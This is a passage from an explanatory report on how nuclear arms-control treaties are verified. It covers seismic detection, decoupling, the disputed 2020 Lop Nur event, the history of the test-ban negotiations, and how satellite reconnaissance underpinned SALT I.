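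In his 2026 paper, Kitov applied the method to an area around Lop Nur on 21, 22 and 23 June 2020, using 76 past events as templates. He set the detector to allow one signal a minute at each station, most of which would be noise, and kept only groups of signals that fitted a common origin. That left 30 events, compared with one in the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin. Analysts had not yet checked the 30 events. In earlier trials, reviews by experienced analysts had added 50 to 70 per cent more events to the bulletin.

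Detecting more events makes identification harder. Twenty of Kitov's 30 events occurred during the same nine-hour period of the day, which suggests mining and other industrial activity, but analysts still have to work out what caused each one.

Researchers have tried to automate this step with machine learning, in which software learns from labelled examples how to sort recordings. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) compares seven algorithms that sort events into seven classes, including nuclear explosions, chemical explosions, collapses, and "felt" and "damaging" earthquakes. The last two labels are a weakness, since whether anyone felt an earthquake depends partly on how many people live nearby.

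Identification software also has few nuclear tests to train on. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) covers the US Pacific Northwest, where no country has ever tested a nuclear weapon. Software trained there can learn to tell earthquakes from chemical blasts, but it has no examples of nuclear tests. Even at Lop Nur, only about half of China's 45 known tests were underground, and the largest of those were far stronger than the events now in dispute. Dengler's *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the last ten tests, between 1990 and 1996.

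Suppose a classifier wrongly labels one harmless tremor in a hundred as a nuclear test. Kitov's ten events a day come to about 3,650 a year in that one area, and about 36 of them would be false alarms. If China carried out one secret test a year and the classifier always caught it, only about one alarm in 37 would be real. This is O'Neill's problem of ambiguous evidence, and a lower detection threshold makes it worse unless identification also improves.

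### Decoupling

An explosion in close contact with rock crushes and cracks it, and much of the shock travels outwards as seismic waves. Setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, known as decoupling, weakens these waves, so a large explosion resembles a small one. The United States measured the effect in 1966 with a nuclear test called Sterling in a salt dome in Mississippi. The test's seismic signal matched that of an explosion about 70 times smaller.

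*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) reports that a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences study treated a factor of 70 as the largest reduction on record and expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in other rock. By the Kazakh formula, a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.4 and a factor of 20 by about 1.

Decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic waves, makes yield estimates much less certain. An analyst who suspects it cannot tell from the waves how much the cavity weakened them, and so has to assume a factor and multiply the yield estimate by it.

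### The event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "China conducted one such yield-producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020" (Michigan Public, 2026). He also said China had used decoupling to hide its testing. According to Liang, this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT.

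Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave some evidence, saying that an International Monitoring System station at Makanchi, Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km away at Lop Nur (Al Arabiya English, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He saw very little chance that it was anything but "a singular explosion".

The CTBTO's account changed. On 6 February Floyd said its system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the day in question. On 17 February he said it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at 09:18 UTC, and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. Osugi finds it unclear why the second statement came so late. The statements are compatible, since the system can detect an event that nobody can identify, but the first gave the impression that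 there was nothing to explain.

NORSAR also found a small signal at 09:18. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, which fits an explosion, but NORSAR warned that small earthquakes can produce the same pattern when only one station has good data. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume.

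In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched public earthquake catalogues and found only the magnitude 4 earthquake of 10:38, about 200 km from the site. They note that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in the tunnels without leaving any sign visible from above.

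### What a magnitude of 2.75 can mean

The formulas that gave 160 and 490 kilotons for North Korea's largest test can also convert the Makanchi signal into a yield. The Kazakh formula gives 10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75), or about 0.0054 kilotons, which is 5.4 tonnes of TNT. The Nevada formula gives about 36 tonnes.

Both formulas come from data on much larger explosions. Explosions below about a kiloton put little of their energy into slow waves, so their magnitude should rise by almost one unit for each tenfold increase in yield, making b close to 1. With that change, the Kazakh formula gives 20 tonnes. The table shows how decoupling by different factors would change each figure.

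| Formula | No decoupling | Factor of 20 | Factor of 40 | Factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, b = 0.75 | 5 t | 110 t | 220 t | 380 t |
| Kazakhstan, b = 1 | 20 t | 400 t | 800 t | 1,400 t |
| Nevada | 36 t | 720 t | 1,400 t | 2,500 t |

The published yield estimates cover a similar range. Osugi cites NORSAR's figure of 3 to 15 tonnes. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's verification work, told Brumfiel (2026) in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the yield might have been perhaps tens of tons, or hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with decoupling. SWP reports a State Department estimate of 10 tonnes, which a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 would raise to 200 to 400 tonnes.

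The magnitude is also uncertain. For the much stronger earthquake at 10:38, the CTBTO's bulletin gave 3.87, the US Geological Survey 4.1 and EMSC 4.2. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude of the 09:18 event would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But that estimate depends on China having decoupled the explosion, which is part of what the United States has to prove. In Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), the independent nuclear analyst Christopher Wright says a chemical explosion of only a few tons could have caused the same shaking. A small earthquake could also have caused it.

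The 12-second gap is open to the same doubt. SWP interprets the second signal as the collapse of the cavity after the explosion, which would fit a decoupled test. In that case both signals should come from the same place, but the CTBTO's coordinates are about 59 km apart, and both lie more than 100 km from the test site. With such weak signals, location errors could explain these distances, so the coordinates neither support nor rule out a collapse. *Science* notes that two earthquakes in quick succession could look the same.

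The geology of Lop Nur is also in dispute. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as built into a salt lake and suited to decoupling, but Liang writes that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock, where decoupling would be less effective.

The US government may know more than it has published. Yeaw declined to say whether it had other intelligence, and intercepted conversations or radioactive traces in the air could be much stronger evidence than a tremor. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding radioactive traces. On the public evidence, a small decoupled nuclear test is possible but unproven.

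### What would narrow the uncertainty

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site, mainly to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. NNSA (2026) lists seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and chemical tracer samplers among the instruments, and says scientists will use the data to check their models and refine detection algorithms. The announcement treats China's alleged 2020 test as fact. *US says it conducted experiment* (Singh, 2026) repeats China's earlier reply that the allegation was "entirely unfounded".

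The results should help seismologists recognise the signs of a decoupled explosion. They will be less useful for the 2020 event, because the waves that reached Makanchi passed through different rock and it is too late to add sensors near the source.

Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told *Science* that the China Earthquake Administration's large seismic network, which is mostly closed to outsiders, must have recorded the event in more detail. Data from more stations would narrow down the location and could show whether the two signals came from the same place. China has not released such data. A US report in 2020 accused it of blocking the CTBTO's access to Chinese seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* from PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute.

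Inspectors could also look for direct evidence on the ground, using sensors that measure gravity or electrical resistance at the surface to detect cavities and broken rock below. Floyd told Kommersant that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia in November 2026. Real inspections cannot take place until the CTBT enters into force, which still requires nine ratifications.

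## What seismology did for the test-ban treaties

Seismologists had few of their present methods when governments first tried to ban nuclear tests. In 1958 they had recordings of only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier of September 1957. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* informed the US National Security Council that the existing American monitoring system could detect underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more but could not identify them as nuclear.

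Radioactive fallout had created the demand for a ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. The United States wanted a control system before it signed anything, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first because it regarded inspections without a treaty as a cover for spying.

### The 1958 plan for control posts

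President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused, saying that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one. He later agreed, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces what became of the conference's technical claims.

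The experts quickly agreed that they could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. For underground tests they had only seismic waves, and they accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. Western experts refused to rely on Soviet-run stations for this, since anyone could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires.

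The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify.

| Proposal | Network | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to hear atmospheric tests | Leave underground tests to existing earthquake stations |
| American | About 650 stations | Identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160 to 170 land posts with about ten seismometers each, plus ten ships | Identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more |

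Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on the British plan. Their report was ambiguous about who would staff the posts, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US documents. The experts also disagreed about the remaining 10 per cent of events, which they estimated at 20 to 100 a year. The West wanted an on-site inspection of every unidentified event, while Moscow wanted a veto over each inspection.

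Even so, the report allowed treaty talks to begin. The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed that they open on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did the same. The halt lasted until September 1961, although nobody built the control posts.

### Rival readings of the same data

In October 1958 the United States carried out another series of underground tests, Hardtack II. The following January its chief delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the agreed network would reliably identify only explosions above about 20 kilotons, not 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, it was clear by the early 1970s that the true number was about zero.

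Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research institute RAND, then calculated that decoupling could weaken an explosion's signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of ten was more likely. In the Sterling test of 1966, the measured factor was about 70.

In November 1959 the two sides sent their scientists back to Geneva to settle these questions. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* shows from the meeting's records that the scientists split entirely along national lines. The Soviet scientists wanted to leave out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 km from an explosion, where the structure of the Earth's mantle weakens the waves. The Americans used every reading. For one test of about 20 kilotons, the Soviet average was magnitude 5.1 and the American average was 4.8.

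The two delegations fitted different formulas to the tests, where M is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons:

American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀(Y)

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀(Y)

The formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons but diverge for small explosions, which mattered most for a ban. The American formula gives a 1-kiloton test a magnitude of 3.65, and the Soviet one gives 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year to be at least as strong as such a test, while the Soviet delegation finally settled on 3,000. The formula that seismologists later adopted for Nevada gives 3.92, almost halfway between the two, so each side had erred in the direction that suited its government.

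Barth found no sign in the records that either government had told its scientists what to conclude. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who strongly supported a test ban, defended the decoupling theory alongside Latter, who opposed one. The data were so limited that honest scientists could disagree, and governments could use the disagreement. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records an argument among senior US officials that a collapse of the talks over controls would look much better to the public than one over Washington's demand for wider disarmament.

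### The quarrel over inspections

In February 1960 the United States tried to avoid the problem of small tests by proposing to ban only underground explosions above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. It also asked to inspect about 30 per cent of unidentified events, or roughly 20 a year in the Soviet Union, which it thought would be enough to deter cheating. A month later Moscow accepted the magnitude limit but no inspection quota, and it also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests.

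When the Soviet Union agreed to this limit, neither side knew that it was about four times as strict for Soviet tests as for American ones. By formulas seismologists later worked out, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the rock transmits seismic waves better.

American scientists found clear evidence of such regional differences only in December 1961, when a 3-kiloton test in New Mexico called Gnome produced stronger signals than a 5-kiloton test in Nevada. Gnome also cast doubt on whether seismologists could guide inspectors to the right place. They estimated its depth at about 130 km, when it was 350 metres, so they would have classed it as an earthquake under the proposed rules. The true site lay outside the 200 square kilometres that Soviet negotiators had been willing to open to inspectors.

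By 1962 better earthquake records had cut the estimate of unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year. Under its earlier 30 per cent rule, Washington would have needed three to five inspections a year, close to what Moscow had offered. But by then Washington had dropped the 4.75 threshold and proposed to ban all underground tests, so inspectors would also have had to investigate weaker events, which were more numerous.

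After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered two or three. They also discussed placing sealed automatic seismometers on Soviet soil, an idea American and Soviet scientists had jointly suggested at a conference in London. In January 1963 the United States would accept as few as seven of these stations, but the Soviet Union would allow only three.

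### A treaty without underground tests

In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a test ban that covered the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans. The American delegation in Moscow tried one last time for a complete ban. It asked for its seismologist, Frank Press, to meet Soviet colleagues, but its hosts said that all the Soviet seismologists were away or unavailable. Within ten days of the start of the talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed on the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty provides for no monitoring system, because the parties assumed that their national technical means would be enough.

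Better detection had made a deal on atmospheric tests possible without Soviet consent to inspections. The treaty also banned tests in outer space, although an American panel had concluded a year earlier that these would be hard to detect. Governments did not hold every kind of test to the same standard of verification.

Richards and Zavales argue that the supposed weakness of seismology did much to prevent a complete ban. They add that the 1958 network, if built, would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, detecting signals a tenth the size of those Washington then said it needed to detect. Much of the improvement in seismological knowledge came just too late. On 1 June 1963, six weeks before the Moscow talks opened, James Brune and two colleagues reported that earthquakes usually produce surface waves five to ten times as large as those of comparable explosions. That finding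 led to the comparison of magnitudes that seismologists still rely on.

But better seismology might not have been enough to secure a complete ban. Khrushchev objected to even a few inspectors because he regarded them as spies. Opposition in the US Senate would probably have defeated a complete ban even with an agreed inspection quota. The American military chiefs backed the partial treaty on condition that extensive underground testing continued. The limits of seismology probably delayed a complete ban, but they also gave people who wanted to keep testing a respectable reason to refuse one.

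### What Vela Uniform bought

Before 1960, American seismologists received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Berkner panel recommended that the US government spend about $18 million a year to improve seismology, and the government did so through Vela Uniform, the part of the Defense Department's Vela programme that dealt with underground explosions. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970, including several large arrays, at $202 million, not adjusted for inflation.

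Part of this money paid for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey installed about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. The stations recorded ground motion continuously on photographic paper, all in the same format. Until then, institutions had rarely shared their recordings, and scientists had found it hard to compare readings from different instruments.

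The stations could not settle the argument over inspections in time for the 1963 treaty, but they changed earth science. With comparable recordings from around the world, seismologists could map where earthquakes happened and how the rock had moved. Their results were important evidence for the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. Peterson (1977), in *Worldwide standardized seismograph network*, calls the network a vital scientific resource.

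Vela researchers also learned how hard decoupling would be for a country trying to cheat. In 1962 they planned to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building the cavity, even though they didn't have to keep the work secret, as a cheating country would.

The underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed gave seismologists most of their data. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 of these tests over the next three decades. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could monitor a complete ban to the standard Washington had wanted in 1963. No government seriously reopened the question of a complete ban until the late 1970s.

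### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, partly because they needed something to show for a summit that had failed to produce a missile agreement. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) write that seismic stations outside the testing country could readily have monitored any of these limits. They think Washington chose 150 because it would interfere least with the American weapons programme.

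Detecting a 150-kiloton explosion was easy, but telling a 140-kiloton explosion from a 170-kiloton one was harder. American analysts had derived their formula relating magnitude to yield mostly from tests in Nevada, so they had to correct it before applying it to Kazakhstan. They had known since the mid-1960s that it needed such corrections, when it gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

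In 1976 the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claim. The centre's scientific advisers agreed in 1977 that its estimates needed correcting, but they recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

According to formulas that seismologists published later, a legal 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula converts to about 470 kilotons. Correcting for half of the difference between the sites still gives about 265 kilotons. The U.S. government's own formula was secret and its errors may have been smaller, but a half correction could make a legal test look like a violation. From 1981 to 1990 the Reagan and Bush administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet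 Union of "likely" violations.

Officials also misused the margin of error. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But the chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less is about one in 40, and it is just as likely to be measured at 600 or more, so a government that wanted to cheat could not count on errors in its favour.

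Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining several kinds of seismic wave. If each of n independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, the combined estimate is accurate to within

F = K^(1/√n)

so three methods, each good to a factor of two, together give about 1.5. The remaining remedy was to learn the true yields of some Soviet tests. The treaty provided for both sides to exchange such figures, but only once they had ratified it. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification, with some senators citing doubts about yield estimates, and so prolonged the uncertainty that worried them. The exchange finally took place in June 1988.

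Some supporters of arms control were also in no hurry to ratify. President Carter wanted a complete ban and feared that a debate on the lesser treaty would let opponents attach conditions that would block that ban.

### Private seismometers in Kazakhstan

President Reagan responded to the dispute with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

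The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that properly calibrated seismic methods would be about as good as CORRTEX. CORRTEX also requires the testing country to announce the explosion and let foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote that some officials saw this as an advantage because time spent on CORRTEX made it easier to put off a complete ban.

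In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. Governments had argued over stations of this kind since 1958. The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, so the stations at first had no Soviet explosions to record, but their installation showed that Moscow would admit American instruments. In 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Academy to set up a larger network.

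The White House did not take advantage of this. In 1987 it rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 government stations in the Soviet Union, while criticising seismologists for having no data from there. The following year it told Congress that comparing such stations with CORRTEX would serve "no practical purpose".

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear test at the other's site. According to press reports, CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS claimed that distant Soviet seismometers had put it at 140, as planned. The gap is within CORRTEX's stated error, but the results were awkward for Washington because American officials had accused Moscow of cheating based on estimates with larger errors.

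The two governments finished new verification rules, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month later, before the treaty entered into force, so there were no Soviet tests left on which to use the on-site measurements that diplomats had spent years negotiating.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that American opponents of a test ban used verification as a pretext. Neither was neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and van der Vink for the university consortium. But several parts of their case do not depend on their opinion. The technology office found that all the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, Gaffney openly described the delaying tactic, and the 1990 compliance report dropped the claim of "likely" violations. Caution may explain the half correction of 1977, but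 not why the White House turned down the stations that could have provided better data.

### The ban on all tests

During these disputes, an international body called the Group of Scientific Experts was preparing the technical side of a complete ban. The Geneva disarmament conference had set it up in 1976, on a Swedish proposal. Its members designed a worldwide seismic network and tried it out in exercises in 1984 and 1991. A third exercise, begun in 1995, became the forerunner of the International Monitoring System.

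Politics determined when governments used this work. The Soviet Union announced a moratorium in October 1991, France followed in April 1992, and later that year the US Congress suspended American tests and ordered an end to them after 1996 unless another country kept testing. Negotiations on a complete ban opened in January 1994. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, adds that in 1995 governments extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, based on a promise to finish the test ban by 1996. They kept the promise, and the CTBT opened for signature in September 1996. Van der Vink and Paine had written in 1993 that technical limits no longer held back progress, which depended mainly on whether Washington would stop testing.

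The US Senate rejected the CTBT in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Approval needed two-thirds. Pierce Corden, an arms-control specialist, lists the concerns that senators raised after hurried hearings and three days of debate. They doubted that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests and that anyone could verify the treaty. They also feared that undetected cheating could do harm, and doubted that the treaty was worth much as arms control. Better seismometers could have helped with verification and cheating, but they would not have helped the United States maintain its warheads.

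Days before the vote, Spring (1999) made the opponents' case in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. He argued that seismic monitors could not reliably detect low-yield tests, and cited reports that US intelligence could not tell whether Russia had conducted a secret test that September. His other objection, which would apply even if detection were perfect, was that nobody could enforce the treaty because China and Russia could veto any action in the UN Security Council.

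His point about small tests has some merit. The threshold proposals of 1960 and the treaty of 1974 set limits near or above what seismologists could measure, but the CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, however small. No seismic network can detect arbitrarily small explosions, so some uncertainty will always remain. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports supporters' reply that any test small enough to escape detection would be too small to affect the strategic balance.

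Detection has improved greatly since the vote. More than a decade after the treaty was signed, Gregory van der Vink reported that new methods using regional waves had reduced the number of problem events to less than about one a year. When the network detected a North Korean test, an expert quoted in Ploughshares Fund's *Bombers vs. verifiers* predicted that the United States would ratify within a year, but it still has not. If doubts about monitoring had been the main obstacle, this progress should at least have prompted another vote, but the Senate has not held one.

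Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023, saying that it was only matching the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The decision was not based on any seismic finding, and Russia remains a signatory.

By October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who supports the treaty, writes there that no state is openly violating it. The United States accuses Russia and China of very small secret tests, but nobody has independently confirmed them. President Trump's threat to resume American testing still stands.

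The United States and China, the accuser and the accused in the Lop Nur case, are among the nine states that must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force and allow inspections. Kimball suggests that the nuclear powers meanwhile agree on voluntary measures at their test sites to show that they are complying with the ban. Campaign groups proposed something similar in 2005, but some governments dismissed it as premature.

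## Reconnaissance satellites and the missile limits of 1972

A seismometer can record a nuclear test from another continent, but it provides no information about the missiles that would carry the bombs. A government has to see its rival's territory to count those missiles, and in the 1950s the Soviet Union kept most of its territory closed to foreigners. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan for each side to photograph the other from aircraft. Coe and Vaynman note in their online appendix that the Soviet Union refused because it regarded the flights as spying.

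The United States photographed the Soviet Union without permission. Its U-2 aircraft flew over the country from 1956 until a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. That August, an American satellite began taking the pictures instead.

### What Corona could see

The satellite belonged to Corona, a secret programme that Eisenhower had approved in February 1958. According to *CORONA*, a history from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, twelve missions failed before one worked, though it carried no film. The first mission to bring back pictures was launched on 18 August 1960. It photographed 4.3 million square kilometres of Soviet territory and returned more film than the whole U-2 programme had up to then.

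Corona satellites returned their film in a capsule that an aircraft caught in mid-air, so analysts saw nothing until the capsule was down. A satellite stopped being useful when its film ran out. Later versions carried several capsules. According to the NRO, Corona took more than 800,000 images, each covering about 16 by 190 km, and flew 145 missions, the last on 25 May 1972, one day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first missile limits.

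Ground resolution is the size of the smallest detail that a picture shows separately. Corona's first cameras had a resolution of about 12 metres (another NRO summary gives 8), and its last cameras reached 1.5 to 2 metres. SIPRI's *The technology of verification*, a chapter of its 1985 book, gives the geometry behind such figures:

l / L = f / H

where L is the length of an object on the ground, l its length on the film, f the camera's focal length and H the satellite's altitude. At 150 km, a camera with a focal length of 0.6 metres takes pictures at a scale of 1 to 250,000, so a millimetre of film covers 250 metres. If the film can separate 150 lines in each millimetre, the smallest visible detail is about 1.7 metres. Vibration and the atmosphere blur the picture further.

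A longer focal length shows more detail but takes in less ground. SIPRI calculates that a camera as sharp as the Hubble Space Telescope would, from 200 km, photograph a strip only 800 metres wide on film 23 cm across. The United States used Corona to search wide areas and Gambit for a closer look. Gambit flew from 1963 with a resolution of about 0.6 metres, according to SpaceFromSpace's *Declassified satellite programs*, an unofficial online table.

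A low satellite circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, while the Earth turns 22.5 degrees beneath it. At Moscow's latitude, that leaves about 1,400 km between one pass and the next, so a camera covering a strip 190 km wide needed about a week to photograph the whole gap. Cloud could spoil any of those passes, so Corona was poor at watching a crisis but could keep track of anything that stayed in place for months.

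### Silos, submarines and warheads

A missile silo is a deep shaft with a heavy lid. It can't be moved, and digging one takes many months and leaves heaps of earth, new roads and a fence. In a memorandum about Corona's value, the CIA (1970) reported that American satellites had found 215 new Soviet silos in existing long-range missile complexes in the year to March 1970, including 169 found by Corona. The satellites had also found 65 new silos at two sites that had held shorter-range missiles.

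Nobody could know how many silos the satellites had missed, so analysts relied on repeated coverage. The Space Review reports that they were confident Corona would have photographed any long-range missile deployed in the areas it covered.

Submarines move, but a country builds them in a few coastal shipyards and has to bring them back to port. Analysts who know how many launch tubes each class has can calculate the total number of tubes by counting the submarines of each class.

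A warhead is a cone no longer than a person, and it sits with others under a missile's nose cone, inside a closed silo or submarine. A satellite camera could not see it there, however sharp the image.

In January 1967 the State Department drafted a proposal to freeze missile numbers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1967), the heads of the US armed forces, pointed out in their review that the draft did not limit changes to the missiles themselves because the United States could not detect such changes with its own intelligence.

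### Counting launchers instead of warheads

SALT I followed the same approach. Under the *Interim Agreement* (1972), neither side could start building new silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. Each side also had a ceiling on submarine launchers, which it could reach only by scrapping older launchers one for one.

| | Launchers in 1972, including those under construction | Ceiling | Old launchers to scrap to reach the ceiling |
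|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 656 | 710 | 54 |
| Soviet Union | 740 | 950 | 210 |

Once the Soviet Union had 740 submarine missile launchers, adding a submarine with 12 tubes required it to begin dismantling 12 older launchers when the new submarine started its sea trials. American satellites could photograph both the submarine and the demolition. In October 1976 CIA director George Bush sent a White House panel the agency's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976), on how the Soviet Union was carrying out the dismantling.

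Limiting the number of launchers did not limit the number of warheads. From 1970 the United States replaced 550 single-warhead Minuteman missiles with a new model that carried three warheads, each aimed at a separate target. This raised the number of warheads on those missiles from 550 to 1,650 without adding any launchers.

Later treaties dealt with warheads through counting rules, which assign a fixed number of warheads to every missile of a given type. Satellites and other sensors can't count the warheads on a particular missile, but they can follow flight tests, which reveal how many a type can release. The START treaty of 1991 gave the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, a count of ten and allowed 154 of them:

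154 launchers × 10 warheads = 1,540 warheads

If Moscow had put only six warheads on each missile, the treaty count would still have been 1,540 warheads, although the true number would have been 924. Negotiators accepted this error because both sides could check the treaty count, while nobody could see the true number.

Counting rules also reflected bargaining. START counted a bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, although it could carry a dozen or more bombs.

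### How treaties came to protect spying

Under Article V of the *Interim Agreement*, each side was to use its own "national technical means of verification" to check compliance. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification. Article XII of the ABM Treaty has almost the same wording.

As late as 1960, Soviet spokesmen called it unlawful to gather intelligence by satellite. In July 1963, Nikita Khrushchev suggested to Belgium's foreign minister that satellites could verify a nuclear test ban in place of inspectors. By then the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites, and satellites also let Moscow answer demands for inspection without letting inspectors into the country.

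In *The Faces of Verification*, which the US government released in 2025, Perry (1977) stresses how much the negotiators left vague. The 1972 treaties protected "national technical means" only when a state used them consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law", and they defined neither phrase. Soviet negotiators said informally that the U-2 flights had been espionage. It never became clear whether they objected to aircraft in their airspace or to the sharpness of the pictures, and the American delegation did not press them. The treaties protected American photographic satellites even though the United States did not publicly admit to having them until 1978.

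The promise not to conceal had a large exception, because it required no changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stated for the record that it attached particular importance to the promise for submarines that were fitting out or in port.

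Vague wording caused trouble over missile size. The two sides agreed not to increase the dimensions of silos "significantly", which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15 per cent. A 15 per cent increase in both depth and diameter would increase a silo's volume by 52 per cent. The agreement also barred converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but the Soviet Union refused to define "heavy", so the United States issued its own definition.

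The Soviet Union then developed the SS-19, a much larger replacement for one of its light missiles. According to *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, the missile first flew in early 1973, and American intelligence could not estimate its size confidently enough to question Moscow until early 1975. When a senator called such changes a clear violation, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger replied that they violated only "our interpretation of our unilateral statement".

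The two governments also argued over new Soviet silos that Moscow described as launch-control centres. This dispute is one of several complaints in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. Satellites had found the shafts, but pictures alone couldn't show what they were for.

Later missile treaties repeated the promise of non-interference, and the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which is still in force, contains a similar promise about monitoring nuclear tests.

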